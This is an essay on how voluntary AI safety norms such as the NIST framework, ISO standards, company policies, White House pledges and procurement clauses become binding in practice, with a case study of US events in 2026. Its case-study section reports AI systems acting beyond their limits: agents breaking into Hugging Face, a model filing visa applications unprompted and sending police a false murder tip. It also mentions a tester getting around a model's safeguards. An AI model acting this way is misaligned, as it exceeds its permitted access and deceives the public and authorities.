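# How voluntary AI safety norms become binding, and who answers for them

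## What voluntary AI safety norms are and how rules are ordinarily made

A voluntary AI safety norm is a standard, framework, code or promise about building or using artificial intelligence safely that no law requires anyone to follow when it first appears. Lawyers use the term soft law for norms that are meant to guide conduct but create no legal duty by themselves, and hard law for the statutes, regulations and judgments that courts and agencies can enforce. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) cites a survey by the legal scholars Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant that found 634 soft law programmes on AI worldwide as of 2019, about 95 percent of them from the preceding five years.

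Most of these texts have stayed optional. Others have hardened, meaning that an organisation that ignores them may lose a contract or a legal defence, or may break the law. Critics say that hardened norms have the force of rules without democratic accountability. Testing that criticism requires knowing who wrote the norm and what the public would have received if a legislature had made the same rule.

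### Who writes the norms, and who is absent

Governments write some voluntary AI safety norms. The main American example comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement institute in the Department of Commerce. NIST is not a regulator, and Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System* notes that it has no control over other agencies' work on standards. In a provision now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress told NIST to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI within two years of January 2021. Congress also told NIST to draw on industry best practices and forbade it to require particular products.

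NIST published version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* on January 26, 2023. It sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to the framework, NIST took comments on a concept paper and two drafts and held three workshops. The work took 18 months, and by NIST's count more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed. NIST put the feedback online.

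That process is open by the standards of soft law, but it favours organisations with staff who can read drafts. Someone denied a loan by an AI system is unlikely to have commented. NIST reports that AI standards in general need many perspectives "not typically involved in standardization", including those of people affected by AI systems.

International standards bodies write a different sort of norm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-profit network of national standards bodies, some independent of government and some state-owned. It publishes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, chooses objectives such as fairness,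 assesses the impact of its systems and keeps records. Outside auditors can verify compliance. But the company decides how fair or robust its systems must be, so two companies could both comply and sell systems that differ greatly in safety. Hadfield and Clark object that the standard leaves all of the technical detail to the business.

The people who draft ISO standards are mostly industry experts, and most of them work for companies that will use the standards. Each country has one seat, usually held by its national standards body. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would therefore have to take part as advisers to that body, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that they had so far played little part. Public-interest groups also struggle to participate. Most of the experts who contributed to the Ada Lovelace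 Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a study of standard-setting for the EU's AI Act, named prohibitive barriers, including the time required, the opaque process and the dominance of industry voices.

Reading the finished text costs money too. ISO (2023) sells the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001 for 225 Swiss francs. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the copies. Such prices are much harder to defend for a rule than for an optional manual. ISO knows that its standards can become rules, because it reminded reviewers on the cover of the final draft that national regulations may come to refer to them.

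Companies also write norms for themselves. In a frontier safety policy, a developer of the most capable AI models describes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the AI company Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By July 2026 the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has sections on regular risk reports, redactions and outside review. Nobody outside the company has a vote on the text. GovAI's analysts thought the risk reports were useful for transparency but still relied largely on self-reporting. They worried that competitors would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but they preferred candour about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. California's SB 53, a 2025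 statute, gives such policies some legal weight.

A pledge to a government is the least formal of these norms. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their AI systems for security risks before release, partly through outside experts. They said the commitments would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Officials and company executives agree on the wording of a pledge, and they need not show a draft to legislators or the public. Sometimes the public does not see the final version either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House had still not released a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August.

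### The ordinary route to a binding rule

In the United States, a binding rule ordinarily begins with a statute. A member of Congress introduces a bill, a committee considers it, both chambers pass it and the President signs it. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make NIST's voluntary framework mandatory in this way, though only for federal agencies. If it passed, voters would know which elected officials were responsible.

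Statutes tend to state a duty in general terms and leave the detail to an agency. The agency makes a rule by notice and comment, a procedure Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes the proposed rule, or at least its substance, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may send written comments. The agency must consider them and publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Courts have read the Act to require the agency to answer every significant comment.

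A person or company harmed by the rule can then sue. The judge will set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. Judges apply the same test when an agency repeals a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the federal highway safety agency because it had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequate reasons. Judges stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute in 2024, when the Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

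| What the public gets | From the statute | From the agency rule | From court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Elected members vote | The agency may act only within the power that Congress gave it | Judges strike down rules that exceed that power |
| Participation | Elections, committee hearings, contact with members | Written comments from anyone | Argument by the parties; outsiders may ask to file briefs |
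| Published text | Free | Proposed and final rules, free | Court opinions |
| Reasons | Not required, though debates and committee reports often supply them | Statement of basis and purpose; answers to significant comments | The judge's written explanation |
| Appeal | Constitutional challenge | Lawsuit in federal court | A higher court |
| Repeal | A later statute | A new rule by the same procedure, or an act of Congress | A later ruling; Congress can also amend the statute |

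The 1946 Act exempts policy statements and interpretive guidance from notice and comment, so agencies can issue a good deal of influential text without it. Making a major rule through the ordinary process often takes years, and litigation can add more.

NIST's framework has some of the safeguards in this table. Congress authorised it, the public could comment, and the text is free. But NIST had no duty to answer the comments, and a company that objected to the result would have had little chance in court, because judges generally review only agency action that has legal consequences. NIST can also change the framework without a vote in Congress. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST is now revising the text. These gaps do little harm while organisations are free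 to ignore the framework. They become a problem if someone later makes it compulsory without adding the missing safeguards.

### Democratic accountability and due process

People who object to voluntary norms that have become binding often conflate two complaints, a lack of democratic accountability and a lack of due process. Democratic accountability is the public's ability, through elected bodies, to authorise a rule, question those who made it, and change it. Due process requires that the people affected by a rule have notice of it, a chance to be heard, reasons for decisions, and independent review.

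A rule can have elected backing or a fair procedure without having both. Suppose a legislature passes a law that lets an agency bar an AI supplier from public work without telling the supplier why. The law has full elected backing, but the procedure is unfair. Now suppose a private standards committee circulates every draft, answers each objection in writing and lets an independent panel hear appeals. Its procedure might be better than that of many agencies, but voters cannot remove or overrule its members. The remedies also differ. An appeals panel would fix the fault in the law, but only an elected body can give the committee a mandate.

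### Trial before enactment, or approval before duty

Defenders of starting with voluntary norms point to how fast AI changes. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, argues that AI legislation can go out of date before it leaves committee, and that agencies often lack the expertise to write technical rules. On this view, policymakers should first try a norm in a form that is easy to adopt and change, see what works, and enact the part that survives. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, calls soft law a "living laboratory" for ideas such as risk assessments and algorithmic audits, and traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the EU in 2019. Business groups also argue that shared standards help trade by sparing companies a different technical rulebook in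 each country. The International Chamber of Commerce makes this argument in *AI governance and standards* (2025), but accepts that standards are no substitute for the role of governments.

The argument from speed fits some voluntary norms better than others. A company can rewrite its own policy in weeks, but consensus standards usually take longer. The International Chamber of Commerce concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with the technology. The final vote on ISO/IEC 42001 alone stayed open for eight weeks. NIST has heard repeatedly that AI standards must be developed faster and with a wider range of people, and it says doing both is especially hard. Voluntary norms meant as a trial for legislation also do not always become law. Liu gives the example of the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary blueprint from 2012 that officials intended to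 put into law. No member of Congress sponsored the 2015 draft bill.

The opposing position is that duties should not arise from texts that no elected official has approved. Its supporters can point to banking. *Between a Soft and a Hard Place* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), by the law professors Cristina Elena Popa Tache and Cătălin-Silviu Săraru, describes how countries often copy the Basel III standards for banks, which are not formally binding, into national law without significant parliamentary debate. Regulators outside the EU adopt European banking standards they had no part in drafting to keep their access to markets. The two professors object to such norms because they govern people without sufficient legitimacy, not because they are flexible.

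Hadfield and Clark make the same point about AI, and Clark works at Anthropic, so the criticism also comes from inside the industry. They describe a "democratic deficit" in which governments hand political trade-offs to private actors who answer to no electorate. They doubt that private bodies should make these choices at all, so more open committees would not satisfy them. They compare AI with steam boilers. When the private Franklin Institute developed boiler safety standards in 1836, everybody agreed that riverboats should not explode, and engineers could be left to work out the rest. There is no such agreement about what counts as unfair discrimination by an algorithm, yet ISO has published a document on bias in AI systems.

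That example is weaker than it looks because the document is a technical report, which contains no requirements. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) observes that standards bodies confine ethics and fundamental rights to such reports, partly because people see the bodies as lacking democratic legitimacy. The boiler comparison still helps sort safety norms. Hardly anyone wants an AI model to help a novice make a biological weapon, and a test for that ability resembles a boiler standard. But people disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the cost of reducing it, and engineers cannot settle those disagreements.

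The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Liu calls for a deliberate path from voluntary norms to enforceable law. Popa Tache and Săraru would keep soft law but add consultation, proportionality tests and review. They disagree about when a norm adopted as a trial should become a duty, and whether a buyer, an insurer or a judge may make it one without an elected body.

Voluntary norms become binding through government contracts, insurance conditions, incorporation by reference into law, European technical standards and codes of practice, statutes and lawsuits that hold companies to their own policies, and international pressure like that used against money laundering by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. Only some of these routes go through a legislature.

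## How to tell whether a voluntary norm has become binding

A company can refuse a voluntary norm without breaking the law, but refusing may do it too much harm to be a realistic option. Officials also sometimes call a norm mandatory when they have no power to punish anyone who ignores it. A document's label is therefore weak evidence of whether it binds. A better test is to work out what would happen to an organisation that refused, and who would make it happen.

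### A test in five steps

1. Find the exact text and its author. News reports often make a norm sound stricter or looser than its wording. Check the date and edition, and whether the text uses "shall", which normally states a requirement, or "should", which normally states a recommendation. If nobody has published the text, outsiders cannot complete the test, and the public cannot hold anyone to account for the wording.

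2. Find who attaches a consequence to it. This is often someone other than the author. NIST cannot punish a company for ignoring its AI risk framework, but a government buyer may decline to sign a contract with that company. If nobody attaches a consequence, the norm is still advice.

3. Estimate the cost of refusal. List what the organisation could lose, such as contracts, insurance cover, market access or a legal defence, and how likely each loss is. Then compare the total with the cost of complying.

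4. Ask whether refusal is a real option. The best evidence is an organisation that refused and what happened to it. Universal compliance proves little, because companies may follow a norm out of fear or simply because it is cheap and sensible. Check too whether a refuser could turn to another buyer, insurer or country.

5. Ask who enforces the consequence and under what legal power. Look for a section of a statute, a contract clause or a court order. An official who cites none may be bluffing, or may hold power under a law that has nothing to do with the norm. The answer also determines whether the refuser can appeal, and to whom.

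The legal question comes last because pressure often works without legal power behind it. Someone who started with the statutes would find no legal duty and stop before checking for other kinds of pressure.

### From advice to legal duty

| Level | What refusal costs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Only the benefit of following it | NIST's framework, for a company whose customers and insurers never ask about it |
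| Expectation | Reputation and official goodwill | A public pledge to the White House |
| Priced | Money or a legal advantage, but less than some organisations would spend on complying | An insurer charges more to companies that do not follow a standard |
| Binding in practice | More than almost any organisation in that position would pay | A regulator rejects every permit application that departs from its guidance |
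| Legal duty | A penalty or court order under a named law | California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state |

The same norm can be more binding for one company than for another. A start-up with one large customer is less free to refuse the norm than a rival with thousands of small ones.

Agency guidance is hard to place on the scale. In *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), the law firm BCLP discusses a draft policy statement on AI accuracy from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It describes a policy statement as normally "the least binding form of guidance" an agency can issue. No company can violate such a statement. But the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and the statement indicates which conduct the agency might consider deceptive, so a cautious company will treat it as more than advice.

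### When American courts treat guidance as binding

American judges have been deciding for decades whether agency guidance is binding in practice. A company can normally challenge an agency document under the Administrative Procedure Act only if the document is "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court set two conditions for finality. The agency must have completed its decision-making, and its action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

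In that case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another federal agency to keep minimum water levels in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish, and ranchers who wanted the water sued. The agency that ran the reservoirs was technically free to ignore the advice, but it would then lose its protection from penalties for harming the fish. The Court held that losing this protection was enough of a legal consequence to let the ranchers' suit proceed.

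The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many cases against agencies, went further in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). In 1998, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued guidance telling state officials to check whether factories and power plants monitored their pollution adequately, and to add monitoring to their permits if they did not. The guidance ended with a disclaimer that it was not final agency action. The court dismissed the disclaimer as boilerplate and looked at how the EPA used the document. It held that guidance is "for all practical purposes 'binding'" if an agency's field staff treat it as controlling, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if companies and states have reason to believe that permits will fail unless they follow it. The court set the whole document aside because the EPA had in effect changed its rules without notice and comment.

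Later judges have applied this doctrine narrowly. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court refused to review EPA guidance on coal mine permits, although mining companies complained that they felt compelled to follow it. The court gave most weight to the guidance's actual legal effect, and states and applicants could ignore it without legal penalty. Commercial pressure alone will therefore seldom persuade a judge that a norm is binding.

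The doctrine also leaves out many of those who help make AI norms binding. The Act covers federal agencies, not private standards bodies or insurers. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that it does not cover the President either. Someone must also be willing to sue, and a company that needs an agency's goodwill may prefer to comply. So a norm can be binding in practice on the scale above without being reviewable in court.

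### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model, and under a voluntary norm it should first give outside testers 30 days of access. Staff, secure facilities and lost sales during the delay would cost $40 million. Testing would save the developer about $10 million by catching faults early, so complying would cost a net $30 million. Customers who bring in $300 million a year, after the cost of serving them, might leave if the developer refused.

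The expected cost of refusal is the probability *p* that refusing drives those customers away, multiplied by $300 million. Refusing and complying cost the same when:

*p* × $300 million = $30 million, so *p* = 10 percent

If the developer puts the probability at 5 percent, refusing has an expected cost of $15 million, which is less than the cost of complying. At 25 percent, the expected cost is $75 million, and the developer will comply even if its managers dislike the norm. Above 10 percent, the norm is still legally voluntary, but the developer no longer has a practical choice about following it.

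The true threshold may be lower. If losing $300 million would bankrupt the developer, its board is unlikely to accept even a 5 percent chance of that to save $30 million. The threshold also falls as the stakes rise. If officials could block the whole model, worth $1.5 billion, a 2 percent chance of that would make the expected loss equal to the $30 million saved.

The developer has to guess these probabilities, mostly from how officials have treated other companies. Officials can therefore push the developer past the threshold by publicly punishing a competitor, without changing the wording of the norm.

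### The federal sequence of 2026

Between June and December 2026, the US government issued a series of voluntary texts on frontier AI, along with one mandatory order.

| Date | Step | Did officials publish the text? | Legal power cited | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Yes | The President's general authority | Any developer |
| June 12 | Export-control letter to Anthropic | No | "National security authorities", according to Anthropic | Nobody, lawfully |
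| Late June | Request that OpenAI limit a release | No | None reported | OpenAI, formally |
| By August 3 | Framework for testing models | Not by September | The June order | Any developer |
| September 29 | Accord with six companies | Yes | None reported | Any company |
| October 9 | Statement that incident reporting is "not optional" | Yes | None | Nobody, according to officials |
| Mid-November | Advice to agencies to limit liability | None reported | None reported | Agencies, and companies that preferred not to report |
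| December 3 | Deadlines under the accord | Yes | None reported | The six companies |

#### The executive order

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is an instruction from the President to federal agencies. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could offer the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that assesses their cyber capabilities.

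Section 3(c) rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. But Tech Policy Press noted that a May draft had also ruled out licensing. The law firm Taft reported in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the White House had cut the review window from a proposed 90 days to 30.

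Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans" (California Insider). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought it was a step in the right direction but worried about the NSA director's discretion. He told the Associated Press that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). OpenAI called the order an important step and said safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions.

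Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warned that the order could become binding because voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become the standard of care, meaning the conduct a court expects of a reasonable company. It added that the classified criteria would not go through notice and comment, and that a developer might not know in advance whether its model met them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raised the opposite possibility, that major developers would decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage.

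Judged by its wording alone, the order is at the level of expectation. A developer that didn't take part might annoy officials but wouldn't break any rule.

#### The letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The letter required a licence before any foreigner, including those in the United States, could have access to the models, and threatened financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

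The legal power was separate from the executive order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department was most likely using the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without notice and comment. The government had not previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thought the Act plausibly covers the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons.

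David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disagreed about the danger and said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

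While the controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and described its situation as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

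Altman's reasoning fits the worked example. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose access to its whole market after reportedly turning down a request, and a limited launch was much less damaging. The evidence is circumstantial, since OpenAI may also have shared the government's security concerns. But for a company about to launch a frontier model in late June, the request was close to binding in practice.

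The administration denied this. When OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 would become widely available, a White House official said "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official correctly cited the June order's ban on mandatory licensing, but the Commerce Department had required a licence under a different law less than four weeks earlier.

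Officials finished the testing framework by August 3 and planned to discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework's contents. The text was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not complete the first step of the test because they could not tell what developers had agreed to or whether the final terms matched the order.

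#### The September accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to oversee those controls, independent audits, and review by an independent committee of each company's board. The commitment followed a series of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

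President Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said it was "almost like a constitution", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. But the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which suggests that a large company could stay out.

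Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation that still left questions open. Congress was deadlocked over AI legislation, which Trump opposed, and played no part in the accord, so voters who disliked it could not judge their representatives by how they had voted on it.

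A signatory that broke its word would embarrass itself and annoy the President. The accord is therefore at the level of expectation, like the June order, though its language is grander.

#### The reporting directive

The next demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said the model had not hacked any system. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

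The task force responded on October 9 in a statement to Axios (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It said that all companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. It said this "notification and remediation process is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". The task force mentioned the September accord but cited no statute, named no penalty, did not define an incident, and gave no deadline beyond "immediately".

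California's SB 53 imposes a legal duty to report critical safety incidents. The state legislature passed it, its text defines these incidents and sets a deadline for reporting them, and the state attorney general can seek penalties in court. The October statement had none of these features. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the statement as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

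The task force had not yet built a system to receive the reports. It held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. It assigned the reporting system to Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

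By mid-November the task force was instead advising federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting of serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post on a software company's website. If that account is right, the task force was again treating reporting as voluntary, five weeks after calling it "not optional". The advice also gave companies no firm protection, because each agency would have to adopt its own limit, and a federal agency's leniency would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

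#### The December deadlines

On December 3 the White House posted dates for the accord's promises on social media. By December 31 each of the six companies is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

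The dates still matter because they make it possible to say that a company is late, which nobody could have done in September. In January, journalists, investors and officials will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, though not whether the audit is any good. If a company misses a date, the government's response will show whether the accord has become more than an expectation.

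### How wording misleads

Ranking the events of 2026 by their official statements alone would almost reverse the order of how binding they were. The October statement sounded like a law, but a company that ignored it faced no stated penalty. In June and July, officials described a process of requests and free choices, while the Commerce Department could close a company's market within hours.

Officials who use strong words may have other legal powers to back them up. The October statement, for example, came from a task force whose leaders include the chair of the FTC, which can sue companies that mislead consumers. A mildly worded request may be only a request, and companies decline many of these without harm. The fourth and fifth steps of the test help to tell these cases apart. They are to find out what happened to the last company that refused and to list the officials' other legal powers.

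Mild wording also makes a norm harder to challenge. If an agency issues guidance and treats it as a rule, a company can ask a court to set the guidance aside, as the power companies did in 2000. OpenAI was formally free to decline the request it received, so it would have struggled to show a legal consequence. Anthropic received an order, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from notice and comment and from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the department was using that Act, Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder to prove.

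The Constitution offers some protection against informal government threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable. The commission could not punish anyone and said it was only giving advice, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them to ask how they had responded. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that this was only advice and ruled the practice unconstitutional. But that protection covers speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech.

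## How government contracts turn guidance into obligations

The US government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts and attaches conditions to them. A company that wants the work has to accept the conditions, including any that began as optional guidance. The guidance is still technically voluntary, because no law forces anyone to sell to the government. But a firm that makes parts for fighter aircraft and has only one possible customer has little practical choice.

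### From guidance to penalty

The process usually starts when NIST or another agency publishes a technical document as advice. The President then tells federal agencies to use it, in an executive order or a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the President's behalf. This instruction binds only officials. Companies become involved when a procurement office writes a clause requiring sellers to follow the document, and contracting officers, who sign for the government, put the clause into new contracts.

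A flow-down clause then extends the duty to firms that have never dealt with the government. The main contractor must impose the same term on its suppliers, who must impose it on theirs. A small software firm three tiers down cannot negotiate the term, because its customer has no power to change it. The firm usually cannot take a dispute to the government either, since the Contract Disputes Act gives that right to the main contractor.

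A company can be penalized for falsely certifying that it complies. It certifies compliance when it signs a form or, in some cases, when it sends an invoice under a contract that requires compliance. If the company knew the certification was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, the government can sue under the False Claims Act of 1863 for three times its loss, plus at least $14,000 for each false claim. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The Supreme Court limited this risk in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) by holding that the falsehood must be material, meaning roughly that it could affect the government's decision to pay, so a trivial lapse is not enough.

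### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

Two cybersecurity documents have already gone through much of this process. The older one began as a substitute for legislation after the Senate blocked a cybersecurity bill in 2012. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for companies that run power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. After a year of public workshops, NIST published the framework on February 12, 2014. It sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In December 2014 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which confirmed NIST's role in developing voluntary cybersecurity standards.

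On May 11, 2017, President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required every agency head to use the framework, "or any successor document", and to report within 90 days on how the agency was managing its cyber risk. The framework became mandatory for federal agencies a little over three years after NIST published it as voluntary guidance, with no change to its text.

This case is easy to defend because the President is responsible for the security of federal agencies, and only agencies took on the duty. The reference to successor documents is more doubtful because it let NIST change what agencies must do. NIST issued version 2.0 in February 2024, adding a sixth function, govern, without needing a President's approval.

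The 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use NIST's cybersecurity framework. It created no duty for private companies, though some states now offer legal protection to companies that follow the framework. Representative Lieu's bill would have Congress impose a similar requirement on agencies for NIST's AI framework.

### From SP 800-171 to a condition of defence work

NIST Special Publication 800-171 reached much further into the private sector. NIST published it in June 2015 to protect sensitive but unclassified government information, such as engineering drawings, on contractors' computers. The second revision contains 110 requirements, including multi-factor login. NIST recommended that agencies use the requirements in contracts, so the publication was closer to a draft contract term than the Cybersecurity Framework was.

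| Date | Step | Could the public comment first? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 | Yes, on two drafts |
| August 2015 | A Pentagon interim rule puts it into contracts | No |
| December 2015 | A second interim rule gives contractors until the end of 2017 to comply | No, but contractors had asked for more time |
| October 2016 | The Pentagon makes the rule final | Yes, on the interim rules |
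| September 2020 | An interim rule adds compliance scores and the first version of CMMC | Comments were open, but the rule took effect before the Pentagon answered them |
| October 2024 | A final rule sets up the current CMMC programme | Yes |
| September 2025 | A final rule puts CMMC into contracts from November 10, 2025 | Yes |

For the first few years the Pentagon mostly took contractors at their word. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. That December Congress told the Pentagon to create a cybersecurity framework for defence suppliers. The resulting Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) makes proof of compliance a condition of winning a contract.

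The first version of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification had five levels. The Pentagon received more than 850 comments on it and cut the levels to three in 2021. A Level 1 company must meet 15 basic requirements and assess itself every year. A Level 2 company must meet all 110 requirements in SP 800-171, and for many contracts an outside assessor must confirm compliance every three years. A Level 3 company must meet 24 more, and government staff assess it. The rule scheduled wider use of outside Level 2 assessments to begin on November 10, 2026.

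In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that CMMC, its cybersecurity certification programme, would affect about 221,000 firms, three-quarters of them small. A year later it raised that estimate to about 338,000. It estimated the cost at about $4 billion a year. A small firm would pay about $105,000 over three years, or $35,000 a year, for an outside Level 2 assessment and yearly confirmations. A small firm that makes only $30,000 a year from defence work would do better to leave the market.

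These estimates omit most of the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. The Pentagon explained that contractors had already been required to meet them since 2017. That is legally sound, but it limited the public debate over CMMC's cost to inspections. The larger duty had entered contracts in 2015 through an interim rule that nobody outside government could comment on beforehand.

In March 2025, MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 to the Pentagon for its compliance with SP 800-171. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, on a scale that goes down to minus 203. MORSECORP did not correct its score for almost a year, and by then it had received a subpoena.

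CMMC is much more democratically accountable than its origins suggest, because Congress asked for a programme of this kind and the final rules went through notice and comment. Its weakness is that contractors owed the duty before most of the procedure took place.

### The exemption for public contracts

The Pentagon could act in this order because procurement rules are partly exempt from the usual notice-and-comment process. The Administrative Procedure Act excludes matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts." This made some sense in 1946, because Congress treated the government as a customer like any other, and a company does not ask for public comment before it changes its purchasing terms. But a customer as large as the government can set rules for an industry. Congress has not repealed the exemption, although the Administrative Conference of the United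 States, a federal body that advises on procedure, recommended this in 1969.

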